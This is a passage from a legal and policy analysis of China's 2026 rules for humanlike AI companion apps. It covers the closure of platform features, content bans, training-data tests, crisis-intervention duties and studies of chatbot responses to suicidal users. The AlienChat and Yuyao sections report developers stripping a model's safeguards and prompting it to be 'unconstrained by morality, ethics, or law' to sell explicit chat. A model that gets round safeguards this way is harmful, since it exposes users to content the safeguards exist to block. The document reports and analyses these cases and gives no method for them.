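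The number of people affected is unclear. The title of Jolene (2026), *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周*, refers to "千万人", which can mean ten million people or just a great many. Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, but most of them may never have made a character.

### Why the companies did it

ByteDance gave "product function adjustments" as its reason. Alibaba did not mention the Measures by name in the passages Chen quotes, but its phrase "humanlike interactive agents" is very close to the regulators' term. Кирьянов (2026), in *Китай ужесточает контроль над ИИ*, also points out that the companies spoke of feature updates, although their dates almost exactly match those of the new rules. Three competitors are unlikely to have dropped the same feature within about two weeks for unrelated reasons.

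But the Measures do not ban user-made characters. Huang told 科技日报 that they set safety limits on human-like services without holding back custom agents, and expected companies to check characters more strictly before publication. This raises the question of why three rich companies chose closure over stricter checks.

Zhang Linghan, who heads the AI law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks platforms closed access to user-made agents to be safe, because they had too many to examine each one. Zhang told 南方都市报 that an agent made for a practical task can acquire an emotional memory and drift into companionship. Zhang calls such drift a violation, which is a little too strong, since a companion service is lawful if its provider fulfils the duties that come with it. Either way, the provider still has the difficulty of working out which characters carry those duties.

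Tian Feng, head of the research institute 快思慢想研究院, points out that the CAC's Shanghai branch removed 14,000 non-compliant characters in a campaign, which suggests that the platforms' own checks had missed many. Platforms also could not rely on reading a character's description, since its use depends on what people later say to it.

Zhang's explanation only partly fits Alibaba's two steps. It accounts for why the company would remove user-made agents first. But Alibaba closed the remaining agents five days later, and it could surely have reviewed the ones it had made itself. It also seems to have been able to identify a "humanlike" group by 10 July, so some sorting was possible. Perhaps the sorting was too unreliable to risk the whole app on, or the feature was no longer worth maintaining without user-made agents.

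Tian puts more weight on the size of the services. Large services must file a security assessment with the regulator, and Doubao and Qwen easily exceed the user thresholds. In Tian's view, this leaves them with unlimited liability for checking what their users create.

Size alone cannot be the reason, however. A new human-like service needs an assessment however few users it has, and Maoxiang stayed open even though, with at least a million monthly users, it is also far above the threshold of 100,000. "Unlimited" is also an exaggeration, at least for the Measures, whose fines are small. The more serious threat is probably regulators' power, under another part of Article 30, to make a provider suspend new registrations or related services. That would endanger one product for a companion app, whereas for ByteDance a fault in a few characters could disrupt an assistant with 200 million daily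 users.

The remaining explanation is commercial. Tian says the leading platforms had already turned towards paid productivity tools, so separating user-made characters from the main app was the cheapest way to comply. A simpler version is that the companies gave up little revenue by removing the characters.

Maoxiang's sales show that characters can earn money in an app built to charge for them, but not that Doubao's characters did. According to 怪哥, Doubao as a whole brings in less than 1 million yuan a day, very little for its number of users, and it began charging late. The comparison with Maoxiang is still less lopsided than the revenue ranking suggests, because Maoxiang's sales on Apple devices average roughly 5 or 6 million yuan a month, and Doubao could exceed that while earning well under 1 million a day. The claim that Doubao's characters earned little is plausible but unproven,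 since neither figure shows how much of Doubao's income came from them.

ByteDance's choices are the best evidence for a combination of these reasons. It removed characters from Doubao, a huge general-purpose app where they were a side feature, but kept them in Maoxiang, which is built around them. Both apps have to check what users make, but only Doubao could solve that problem by deleting the characters. Tian expects it to become normal to offer companionship in separate, dedicated apps with their own content checks and limits on use. Tian also expects licensed companion services for groups such as older people, though the Measures do not create a licence.

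### Where the users went

Many users grieved over the closures, and others quickly looked for replacements. 北京日报 found that people most often discussed moving to Maoxiang, Xingye, Zhumengdao and Yuni Neko. Users exchanged advice on transferring a character's personality to a new app and sometimes on getting around its restrictions. Several companies bought advertisements aimed at the departing users, and Jolene describes smaller firms competing for a share of these users.

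Advertisements show that companies expected new customers, but not how many arrived. If even 1% of Doubao's daily users had moved to Maoxiang, they would have roughly doubled its usual monthly audience. ByteDance owns both apps, so it stood to keep some of the users who left Doubao.

To the extent that people moved, the closures shifted emotional conversation from general assistants to apps designed to encourage it and charge for it. After a 北京日报 reporter had exchanged about ten messages with a new character on Xingye, a window appeared saying that the character's files now held new secrets. Reading them cost 400 "diamonds", or 4 yuan. A record of the character's declaration of love cost 200 diamonds, and changing its appearance cost 99. The notice that the character was an AI was in small, pale grey type that often blended into the background.

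Regulators can at least identify those apps more easily. Among the smaller ones, MoMood suspended its service on 21 May to make changes, and EchoMe was still missing from app stores in mid-July after officials in Hangzhou had told it to withdraw and correct its app. Tian expects small companies that cannot pass a security assessment to disappear, which would force some users to move again.

### The duty to give notice

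Under Article 20, a provider must tell users before it stops offering a human-like interactive service. If advance notice is impossible, it must promptly and publicly announce that the service has stopped. Article 10 also requires providers to set safety requirements for closing a service, as well as for launching and operating it.

The article sets no minimum notice period. ByteDance gave Doubao's users twelve days' notice and a further three months to view their data. Alibaba gave users of its human-like agents six days' notice and no access afterwards. The duty to give notice was not yet in force, but both companies would probably have met it, which makes it a low standard for a relationship that may have lasted more than a year.

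Latham & Watkins describe the notice duty as applying when a provider "ceases a service entirely". On a narrow reading, ByteDance would have owed no notice, since Doubao itself stayed open. That reading seems wrong, because the characters were the part of Doubao that most clearly offered sustained emotional interaction, and a user loses the same companion whether the company closes the feature or the whole app.

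The exception for cases where advance notice is impossible probably covers a regulator's order to stop immediately. It may also cover a provider that discovers a serious safety risk, since Article 24 then requires measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service. It would not cover an ordinary business decision planned for weeks.

Article 20 also doesn't require a provider to refund unspent credit or help users move a character elsewhere. Zhang Li, a law professor interviewed by 法治日报 about companion robots, says makers should be responsible for transferring and deleting data as well as giving notice. This would matter a great deal to someone who has paid 119,800 yuan for a robot whose personality depends on the maker's servers. Article 16 lets users of any covered service ask to copy their chat records, but neither it nor Article 20 sets how long that option must remain after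 the service closes.

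## Banned political, obscene and information-stealing content

Article 8 limits what characters in any companion app can say by listing seven prohibited activities. Item 1 covers political, criminal and obscene content, and item 3 covers the extraction of secrets. Both protect the state and third parties as well as the user. Items 2, 4, 5 and 6 deal with self-harm and abuse, minors, dependence and manipulation. Item 7 covers anything else that breaks laws, administrative regulations or other state rules.

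### The list in Article 8(1)

The table compares シティユーワ法律事務所's translation of the first item with Article 4 of the 2023 generative AI measures and Article 7 of the CAC's draft.

| Content banned by Article 8(1) | 2023 measures | Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Endangering national security, honour and interests | Yes, with "image" in place of "honour" | Yes |
| Inciting subversion or the overthrow of the socialist system | Yes | Not named |
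| Inciting separatism or undermining national unity | Yes | Not named |
| Promoting terrorism or extremism | Yes | Not named |
| Promoting historical nihilism | No | No |
| Violating core socialist values | A duty to uphold them | Only in Articles 6 and 10 |
| Conducting illegal religious activities | No | Yes |
| Promoting ethnic hatred or discrimination | Yes | "Undermining ethnic unity" |
| Stirring up antagonism between groups | No | No |
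| Spreading obscenity, pornography or violence | Yes | Yes, without "pornography" |
| Spreading gambling or instigating crime | No | Yes |
| Spreading rumours | "False and harmful information" | If they disrupt economic or social order |
| Insulting or defaming others, or infringing their rights | In a separate item | Yes |

The repeated items add little, because a companion app that runs on generative AI already had to follow the 2023 measures. Most of the additions are new to the AI rules but were already in older internet rules. The State Council's general rules on internet information services have banned gambling content and incitement to crime since 2000.

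"Historical nihilism" (历史虚无主义) is the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that deny or belittle its achievements, leaders or heroes. A typical example is doubting that a famous revolutionary martyr died as the textbooks describe. In 2021, the CAC opened a hotline for reporting such content, and insulting heroes and martyrs became a crime punishable by up to three years in prison. The term has no precise legal definition, so providers have to infer its limits from official history and past enforcement.

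Core socialist values are twelve official ideals, including prosperity, patriotism, honesty and friendliness. The 2023 measures require providers to uphold them, whereas Article 8(1) bans content that violates them. As worded, the newer rule is less demanding, since a character need not promote patriotism as long as it does not attack it. The phrase "antagonism between groups" comes from the CAC's campaigns against posts that set, for example, men against women or one region against another. It could cover a character that a user has written to share their grudge.

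The political part of the list grew between the draft and the final text. The draft covered this material in three short items and did not name subversion, separatism, terrorism or historical nihilism. It banned only rumours that disrupted economic or social order, a condition the final text drops. The final text is narrower in one respect, because Article 8 binds only providers, while the draft bound those who "provide and use" the services. Users remain subject to the 2023 measures and to criminal law.

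### Secrets and personal information

Article 8(3) prohibits content that induces or tricks users into revealing state secrets, work secrets, commercial secrets, private matters or personal information. 郭 gives the verbs as 诱导 (to induce) and 套取 (to extract by trickery). "Work secrets" are unclassified internal matters of public bodies that could do some harm if leaked. The draft mentioned only "classified sensitive information", so the final text extends a state secrecy rule to protect businesses and private individuals as well.

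Unlike a search tool, which receives the questions a user decides to ask, an AI companion asks its own questions, remembers the answers and often confides something in return. A user who wants sympathy about work also has to describe the work. If an engineer at an arms factory complains of a bad week and the companion asks about it, the engineer may explain which test failed. That detail may be harmless on its own but revealing when combined with twenty others from earlier chats. The engineer might never think of this as disclosure, since it feels like talking to a friend.

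A chatbot can draw information out of users even if no one at the company wants it. A model that has learned to keep people talking will tend to ask follow-up questions. The provider then stores the answers, and Article 16 governs what it may do with them. If the app relies on a model hosted abroad, the answers also leave the country.

Read literally, Article 8(3) would forbid a character to ask for a user's name or birthday, which nearly every companion does. The issuing bodies are very unlikely to have intended this, because Article 6 encourages companionship for older people, and a companion has to learn something about the user. The test is more plausibly whether the character presses for details that the conversation does not need, or gives a false reason for wanting them. A character could then ask "How was work?" but could not make its affection depend on seeing an identity card. The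 provider would not breach this item by receiving a secret that a user volunteers, because the user was not induced to share it.

Another risk is that a user could create a character that steers other people to a fraudulent payment page. The draft required providers to have a management system against telecom and online fraud. Article 9 of the final text no longer lists this system, though it still requires data security and content management.

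### Training data and test questions

Article 11 applies these bans to the material from which a model learns. A provider that pre-trains or fine-tunes a model must:

- use data from lawful sources that complies with the law and with core socialist values;
- clean and label the data, and guard against poisoning (planting harmful examples in it) and tampering;
- make the data more diverse, and use methods such as negative sampling and adversarial training to make the output safer;
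- assess the safety of synthetic data, meaning data that another model has generated;
- check the data routinely and update it regularly;
- protect the data against leaks.

Negative sampling here means showing the model examples of replies it should avoid. In adversarial training, developers attack the model with prompts designed to make it misbehave, then train it on the failures. The draft also required traceable sources and datasets that "embody excellent traditional Chinese culture", but the final text drops both requirements.

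The pass marks come from GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard for generative AI that has applied since 1 November 2025, not from either article. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025, English translation) lists 31 types of risk, covering core socialist values (eight), discrimination (nine), commercial violations (five), other people's rights (seven), and the accuracy and reliability of specialised services such as psychological counselling (two).

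| What the provider tests | Minimum material | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items for each medium, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
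| The model's answers | 1,000 questions checked by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

The provider must update the question banks every month. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates every week.

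A model can therefore give a bad answer to 100 of 1,000 questions and still pass. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, and the test measures the model's raw output before the app's filters remove anything, so the standard is stricter than it sounds. Article 8 has no such tolerance, so a provider whose model scored 97% would still be in breach if a character promoted separatism to a single user.

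The last row of the table prevents a provider from passing with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The questions the model should answer include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. The model has to answer these acceptably, because a refusal counts against it.

The standard fits companion apps imperfectly. Its risk categories follow the 2023 measures, so historical nihilism and illegal religious activities have no category of their own and presumably fall under "other content prohibited by laws". Its tests also use banks of questions, so they may miss a character that drifts into banned content over weeks of role play. The standard is only recommended, but it supports the CAC's filing and testing of generative AI, so a company that ignores it may have trouble with its filing. A related standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, took effect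 on the same day.

An app that only writes instructions for another company's model does no training, so Article 11 may not apply to it at all. Article 8 and the criminal law still apply, as the case of one such app's developers shows.

### The AlienChat case

Two developers began building AlienChat, a companion app for young people, in May 2023. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, they connected it to foreign language models without the security assessment or registration that Chinese rules required. Police arrested them in April 2024 after users reported the app. By then it had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of whom had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan in membership fees.

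Investigators examined 12,495 chat segments from a random sample of 150 paying users and classed 3,618 of the segments, or 29%, as obscene. These came from 141 of the 150 users, so explicit chat was common among paying users.

In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene materials for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to eighteen months. The court based its reasoning on the system prompt, the instructions an app gives a model before each conversation. Zhang reports that the prompts allowed the model to produce explicit sexual content and to be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The developers reviewed characters' background stories but not the conversations. The court also relied on the 2023 measures, which make a provider responsible, as a content producer, for what its AI generates.

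That last step is open to dispute, because a rule that makes a company answerable to a regulator does not automatically make its developers "producers" in criminal law. South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) reports the view of Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, that developers supply a tool and at most help users to generate pornography, so it is questionable to punish them when nobody charges the users. It also reports the arguments of the defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang, who said that the prompt was meant to make the model livelier and better at meeting emotional needs, that the foreign models were prone to sexual replies anyway, and that private one-to-one chats did little social harm. But Zhou acknowledged that the prompt told the model to expect "explicit sexual content", which is hard to reconcile with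 his claim about its intent.

The appeal began on 14 January 2026 at the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court. The court adjourned to consider hearing technical experts and sat again on 21 May. On 3 December 2026, it upheld both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene materials for profit (刘, 2026, *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*). The judgment is final because Chinese criminal cases normally end after one appeal, but the developers can still petition for a retrial.

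The authorities had disagreed about the offence from the start. Police detained one developer for producing obscene materials, prosecutors charged dissemination, and the first court switched back to production after accepting that the chats did not amount to dissemination. The appeal court's addition of dissemination is therefore surprising. *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (徐, 2026) reports that AlienChat ranked popular characters and rewarded their creators. The court may have relied on this, since it would have helped sexual characters reach new users even though each chat stayed private.

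In October 2026, 法治日报 reported a second, similar case. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, had sentenced six people to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months for a sexual chatbot launched on an overseas platform in January 2025. They had broken a model's safety limits and sold role play and images, earning only about 24,000 US dollars. The defendants argued that users chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantial control over the output. No one appealed.

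Both groups had deliberately removed a model's safeguards. Neither judgment settles what happens to a provider whose user gets around reasonable safeguards. That provider is much less likely to face prison, but under Article 8 it could still receive an order to correct the problem, and a fine if it refuses.

Both also committed their offences before the Measures existed, so neither case is an application of Article 8. But a developer can face several years in prison under criminal law for obscene content, a far more serious penalty than the Measures' fines.

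### Hard cases

A romance between an adult user and an AI character is lawful in principle, since Article 14 bars virtual partners only for minors. But the Measures make no exception for explicit content involving a consenting adult, and the final text added "pornography" (色情), a looser term than "obscenity" (淫秽). Criminal law defines obscene material as concrete depictions of sexual acts or blatant promotion of eroticism, and exempts literary works of artistic value. A kiss or a declaration of love should be safe, but a detailed sex scene is not. It is unclear how the rules treat content between these two, which includes most of what romance novels contain, and an improvised chat is unlikely to qualify for the literary exemption.

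Privacy gives the provider only limited protection. 诸张琳, the judge in the Yuyao case, told 法治日报 that courts should distinguish public distribution from closed interaction, and mass generation from generation on request, when deciding how severe the punishment should be. A cautious provider would block far more than the law requires. The South China Morning Post cites reports that developers have lengthened their lists of sensitive words and strengthened their filters since the AlienChat arrests.

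The political risk of a character based on a historical leader depends largely on the period. A Tang dynasty emperor is uncontroversial, but a Mao Zedong character is risky because users will ask it about the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. An assistant can summarise in the third person the Party's 1981 resolution on its history, which acknowledges that Mao made serious mistakes, but a character has to answer as Mao. If it defends the policy, it may offend users whose families starved. If it expresses more remorse than the official verdict allows, a regulator could call it historical nihilism. Refusing to answer breaks the role play. Most providers will probably block the name. A character with a realistic face or voice would also be subject to the draft rules on digital humans.

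A deity is easier to allow as a literary figure than as an object of worship. A chatbot playing the Monkey King from *Journey to the West* can joke with users. One playing Guanyin, the bodhisattva of compassion, can probably comfort a grieving user, but leading prayers or collecting money for incense may count as illegal religious activity. Since 2022 China has required a licence for religious information services online and has largely confined online preaching to approved religious organisations.

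Article 8(1) does not mention fortune-telling, which is not a religion in Chinese law. But the general internet rules ban promoting "feudal superstition", and item 7 of Article 8 incorporates such rules. A character that reads horoscopes for fun is unlikely to attract attention. One that warns of a curse and sells the remedy might also count as manipulation under item 6.

### The argument about censorship

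Critics object that a rule about psychological safety has become another tool of censorship. *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the draft training-data standard used "safety" to mean both protecting people from physical harm and censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unflatteringly. Article 8 also combines the two, with subversion in item 1 and suicide in item 2.

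The usual reply is that such clauses are routine. Article 1 of the deep synthesis provisions lists promoting core socialist values among their purposes, and Latham & Watkins note that other Chinese AI rules share Article 8's emphasis on social morality. Deleting Article 8(1) would lift few restrictions on companion apps, because the 2023 measures would still apply. Singer and Sheehan saw the draft as moving well beyond China's early focus on content control to address a broader range of harms.

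辛 (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, offers a more principled defence in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, which compares the draft with the laws of New York and California. According to 辛, the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let adults decide how close to get to it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide, while the Chinese approach assumes that users who get close to AI are vulnerable and therefore builds social values into the design. This is a good argument for rules against manipulation or abuse. It is a much weaker argument for a ban on historical nihilism, which protects the Party's account of history rather than vulnerable users.

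These clauses are legally routine, but that does not answer the objection about psychological safety. People tell a companion things they tell no one else, and some of their distress has political causes. Suppose a user's father died after a protest, and the user wants to talk about it every night. Article 13 requires a comforting response to extreme emotion, but Article 8(1) may prevent the companion from discussing why the user is grieving. The Measures do not say which article takes precedence. The national standard also requires providers to screen what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter illegal or unhealthy content, so this user could lose access to the companion.

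The standard's minimum question counts also support the critics. A question bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the eight risks under core socialist values, or 400 in all, but only 20 on endangering someone's physical or mental health. However, those eight risks include violence and obscenity, and the standard predates the Measures and covers every kind of generative AI. A standard written for companion services could correct the imbalance, but none exists yet.

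## Self-harm content and the duty to intervene in a crisis

Article 8(2) protects the user rather than the state. It bars providers from generating content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm or suicide, as well as verbal abuse and similar content that damages a user's dignity and mental health. Article 13 also requires providers to act when a user is in danger, even if nothing the AI character said caused the danger.

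The ban covers hinting at suicide (暗示), so a character can break it without mentioning suicide, for example by answering a user's despair with a promise that the two of them will soon be together forever. The Chinese text, which 郭 reproduces, adds "and the like" (等) after self-harm and suicide, so the ban probably extends to content encouraging other physical harm, such as praise for a user who has not eaten for three days.

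The CAC's draft listed emotional manipulation alongside verbal abuse as a way of damaging mental health. The final text moves manipulation to Article 8(6), which covers it only if it leads the user into an unreasonable decision. A character that makes a user miserable through guilt, without getting them to do anything, no longer matches a named example. But item 2 is open-ended, so a regulator could still treat this conduct as similar to verbal abuse.

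### Fiction, cruelty and past attempts

Article 8(2) makes no exception for fiction. In the Chinese legend of the Butterfly Lovers, Zhu Yingtai leaps into her dead lover's grave and the pair emerge as butterflies, which arguably glorifies a suicide. A companion app is unlikely to be penalized for retelling the legend. Role play is riskier because the user has a part in the story. If the app, playing the dead lover, calls on the user's character to follow him into the grave, it is also addressing a real person, who may have said an hour earlier that they wanted to die.

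The ban concerns harm to users, so it makes sense to judge a role-play scene about self-harm by who is reading it and what they have said before. The provider also has to work out whether "I'll do it tonight" comes from the user or the user's character. The simplest way is for the app to step out of the story and ask, though this makes the story less immersive.

Some users want a cruel character, such as a sarcastic rival or a villain. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested one called "Bully Cheerleader" on Character.AI in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*. Insults between two fictional characters do not affect the user's dignity, and ordinary teasing does no harm. Telling a user who has mentioned self-harm that nobody would miss them violates both parts of Article 8(2). A villain who degrades the user every day at the user's own request is a harder case. The text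 does not make consent a defence, and the duty falls on the provider even if the user wrote the character, so the simplest way to comply is to reject such characters before publication.

A user who wants to talk about a past suicide attempt is not asking for encouragement, and Article 8(2) does not prevent the conversation. The character can ask what happened and what helped afterwards, as long as it does not supply methods or present the attempt as noble. A past attempt does not by itself express an intention to try again, but a crude keyword filter will not distinguish the two. In *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that hotline prompts kept interrupting plainly autobiographical talk and made the distress worse. A single complaint does not show how common the problem is, but other users who speak openly about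 their past could easily run into it.

### The two steps of Article 13

Article 13 first gives providers a general duty to identify risks to users promptly and respond to them, while protecting privacy and personal information. It then sets out two levels of response:

1. If the provider finds that a user has developed extreme emotions, it must promptly generate content that soothes the user and encourages them to seek help.
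2. If it finds that a user clearly intends self-harm or suicide, is in some other extreme situation that threatens life or health, or is facing or has already suffered a major financial loss, it must intervene, for example by providing assistance, and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

A model can carry out the first step alone, without anyone else learning of the conversation. The second step discloses the crisis to another person, so the line between the two matters a great deal, but the Measures define neither "extreme emotions" nor "major" loss.

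Translations also differ on how a user must show a threat to life. In the English version in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, the user "clearly expresses" an intention. In the Japanese version by シティユーワ法律事務所, the user clearly shows an extreme state, which could include behaviour as well as words. On either reading, a vague remark about being tired of life falls under the first step.

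The rule on financial loss is broad. Suppose a man calmly tells his AI companion that he has lost the family savings on shares and has not told his wife, who is his emergency contact. He has no thought of suicide. Read literally, Article 13 still requires the provider to contact her. The text also doesn't limit how long ago the loss occurred, so a bankruptcy ten years earlier would count. The rule makes much more sense when a user is sending money to a fraudster, because a quick call could stop the payment. Regulators could improve the rule by confining it to such cases and to losses that have put the user in danger.

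The provider can make these calls only if it has a contact's number. Article 12 requires it to sign a service agreement with users, register them and collect necessary information such as their age and guardian or emergency contact. The draft required contacts only from minors and older people.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme emotion | "Necessary measures" to intervene | Soothing content and encouragement to seek help |
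| Clear talk of suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation, and the provider contacts the guardian or emergency contact | Assistance or other necessary intervention, and the same contact |
| Danger to property | A preset soothing reply and professional help; a call to the emergency contact only for older users | For a major loss, assistance and a call for users of any age |
| Who must give a contact | Minors and older people | All users |
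| A user who presents a major safety risk | The provider restricts or ends that user's service and reports to the authorities | No such rule; Article 24 covers risks in the service |

The last change is an improvement for people in crisis. A cautious provider could have read the draft as an instruction to cut off a suicidal user, who would then have lost a source of comfort when they most needed it.

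人民日报海外版 found in August 2026 that several platforms, including EVE and MoMood, required users who said they were adults to enter their name, identity card number and an emergency contact's phone number. The Measures do not require the provider to check that the number works or that its owner has agreed to be the contact. They also make no provision for adults who have nobody to name, although lonely people are among the most likely to use a companion app. If the contact does not answer, "necessary" intervention might include calling the police, but Article 13 does not mention them.

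Another difficulty arises when a user says they intend to kill themselves and then asks to leave. Article 19 requires the provider to stop the service promptly on request and forbids it to prolong the conversation to keep the user from leaving. The provider can comply with both Article 19 and the duty to intervene by ending the chat, leaving a hotline number on the screen and contacting the person the user named.

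### The human takeover that the final text dropped

Singer and Sheehan called the draft's requirement of a human takeover "striking and logistically complicated". They also report an objection by Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, that the crisis could get worse if another person suddenly appears in a sensitive conversation the user thought was private. Someone who confided in a machine because it would not judge them might feel deceived and leave.

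The objection is strongest against an unannounced switch to a person. A provider could avoid this by warning users at registration and asking before connecting them. Callers to a crisis line also speak to a stranger, though they have chosen to do so. But Daum's concern applies at least as much to the duty the five bodies kept. A call to a parent reveals the crisis to someone the user may have been hiding it from, and most parents have less training than a professional who takes over a chat.

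Geopolitechs counts the removal of the takeover among several rigid requirements that regulators relaxed. A provider may still use human staff. The final text leaves it to decide:

- how to detect a crisis, and how certain to be before acting;
- whether a person or a model replies;
- whether anyone checks an alert before the family hears of it;
- how quickly to act, beyond "promptly";
- what to tell the contact.

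The provider also chooses what assistance to give. The draft required it to offer the option of professional help, but the "corresponding assistance" in the final Measures might mean no more than giving the user the number of the national mental health hotline, 12356. The provider must account for its choices in its security assessment, which under Article 23(3) covers how it identifies extreme situations, responds to emergencies and manages interventions.

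OpenAI has made very different choices for a similar feature in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user may nominate another adult as a contact, who has a week to accept. The user can remove the contact at any time. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start that conversation first. Trained staff then review the case, and OpenAI aims to complete the review within an hour. The message to the contact gives only the general reason for concern and includes none of the chat.

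Article 13 would allow a Chinese provider to copy the warning, the review and the short message, but not to make the whole system optional. A mandatory system should protect more people, since someone in despair may never have opened the settings page, though it also includes people who would have refused for good reasons, such as having a violent parent.

Cui Jingzi, a postdoctoral researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology's law school, wants human review in China as well. In a November 2026 article in 法治日报, Cui called for a procedure to correct wrong risk flags, so that an algorithm's mistake does not lead to unjustified restrictions. Cui also proposed a level between ordinary chat and the emergency call for users who depend too much on the AI or show clearly distorted judgement. At that level, the service would give stronger reminders, change the interaction and encourage the user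 to see other people.

The scholars 董 and 汪 object that the Measures identify vulnerable users by a single criterion, and they would add mental state as a second. An adult with severe depression could then receive special protection before a crisis. However, the provider would first have to learn of the illness, which few people would want to disclose to an app.

### How many alerts would be wrong

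Human review matters because people in crisis are rare among an app's users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a companion app has 1 million weekly users and the same share show such signs. Suppose also that its detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, two rates invented for this example.

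| Users | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Showing signs of suicidal planning | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Everyone else | 998,500 | 9,985 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 11,335 |

About 12% of the alerts are correct (1,350 ÷ 11,335). The detector also misses 150 people. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If 1% of users showed signs of planning, which is conceivable for an app that attracts lonely people, about 48% of alerts would be right. With the original 0.15%, half of the alerts would be right if the detector wrongly flagged 0.135% of other users instead of 1%. OpenAI's estimate is also uncertain because the company used imperfect tools to find these conversations.

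Reviewers would remove most of the false alerts, but also some of the real ones. If they judged nine out of ten alerts correctly, they would pass on 1,215 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so 55% of the remaining alerts would be real. They would also dismiss alerts about 135 people in danger, raising the number missed from 150 to 285. At five minutes per alert, the work would take about 24 full-time staff. The draft's human takeover would have needed about 140 if each of the 11,335 alerts had led to a half-hour conversation.

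A mistaken call to a parent can do lasting damage. It may reveal that the user is gay, has an AI partner or has been complaining about the parent for months, and a violent parent may punish the user for what they learn. Users who hear of such calls will say less or move to an app that does not make them. Families who receive several false alarms may ignore a real one.

If a provider fails to recognize a crisis, a user may die when a call might have saved them. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) attributes most failures of the company's safeguards to a classifier that rated content as less serious than it was. This suggests that providers should pay particular attention to people who play down their distress.

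With these figures, calling the contact of every flagged user is worthwhile only if the average right call does more than 7.4 times as much good as the average wrong call does harm. Most right calls would not save a life, so this condition is harder to meet than it may seem. China's suicide rate is roughly 5 to 10 per 100,000 people a year, or one or two deaths a week among a million average people, compared with 1,500 users who show signs of planning. Companion app users are not average, and a call may also prevent an injury or get someone into treatment. Still, weak evidence justifies a soothing message much more easily than a call, because the message does very little harm to a wrongly flagged user.

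A provider could respond gently to every alert, ask the user directly about suicide, and contact the family only after the user gives a clear answer and a person checks the case. The word "clearly" in Article 13 supports this order, though a user who stops answering would need a quicker decision. However, the penalties may lead a cautious provider to call families too often, because a missed case could bring the higher fine for harm to life or health, while the Measures set no specific penalty for a needless call.

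### How chatbots respond to suicidal users

Providers also need to train the model to reply well once it has recognised distress. Article 8(2) gives them a reason to train it to refuse anything about suicide, but Article 13 requires it to stay in the conversation and soothe the user.

In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) studied this conflict in eight language models, using three sets of messages in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They argue that refusing to engage with such a person can itself be a safety failure. In six of the models, they found signs that the same internal pattern of activity may produce both this refusal and the refusal of harmful requests. Telling the models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts, or suppressing refusal directly, made them engage more but did not reliably make their replies safer, and sometimes made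 them riskier. A provider therefore cannot meet Article 13 just by loosening its filters.

Models can also withdraw without refusing outright. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025), the tested model appeared to become more distant as users disclosed more risk factors during a conversation, even though their need for Article 13's soothing content was growing.

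The two steps also require a judgement that chatbots make poorly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a 2026 review of eleven studies, found that chatbots agreed adequately with experts at the lowest and highest levels of risk but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. The line between extreme emotion and a clear threat to life often falls within that middle range. None of the 29 commercial chatbot agents the review covered met its criteria for an adequate response.

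Teenagers are an even harder case because they often disclose suicidal thoughts indirectly and gradually. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, another 2026 review, reports that newer chatbots respond much better to explicit statements. But it also cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content to a fictional 13-year-old 44% of the time.

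Some developers have made clear progress. In October 2025 OpenAI scored an updated GPT-5 at 91% compliance with its own standards on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI's clinical experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, so a regulator could not expect there to be one correct form of "soothing content".

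Liao and colleagues provide the most useful comparison for the Measures because they tested companion apps and general assistants under the same conditions. The team, most of them from Singapore's media and technology regulator, had a language model play six people, from teenagers to an older person, each in one version with passive suicidal thoughts and another with an explicit plan. Between May and July 2026, these simulated users held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants. GPT-5.4 then labelled any harmful behaviour in each reply.

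| Service | Average harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
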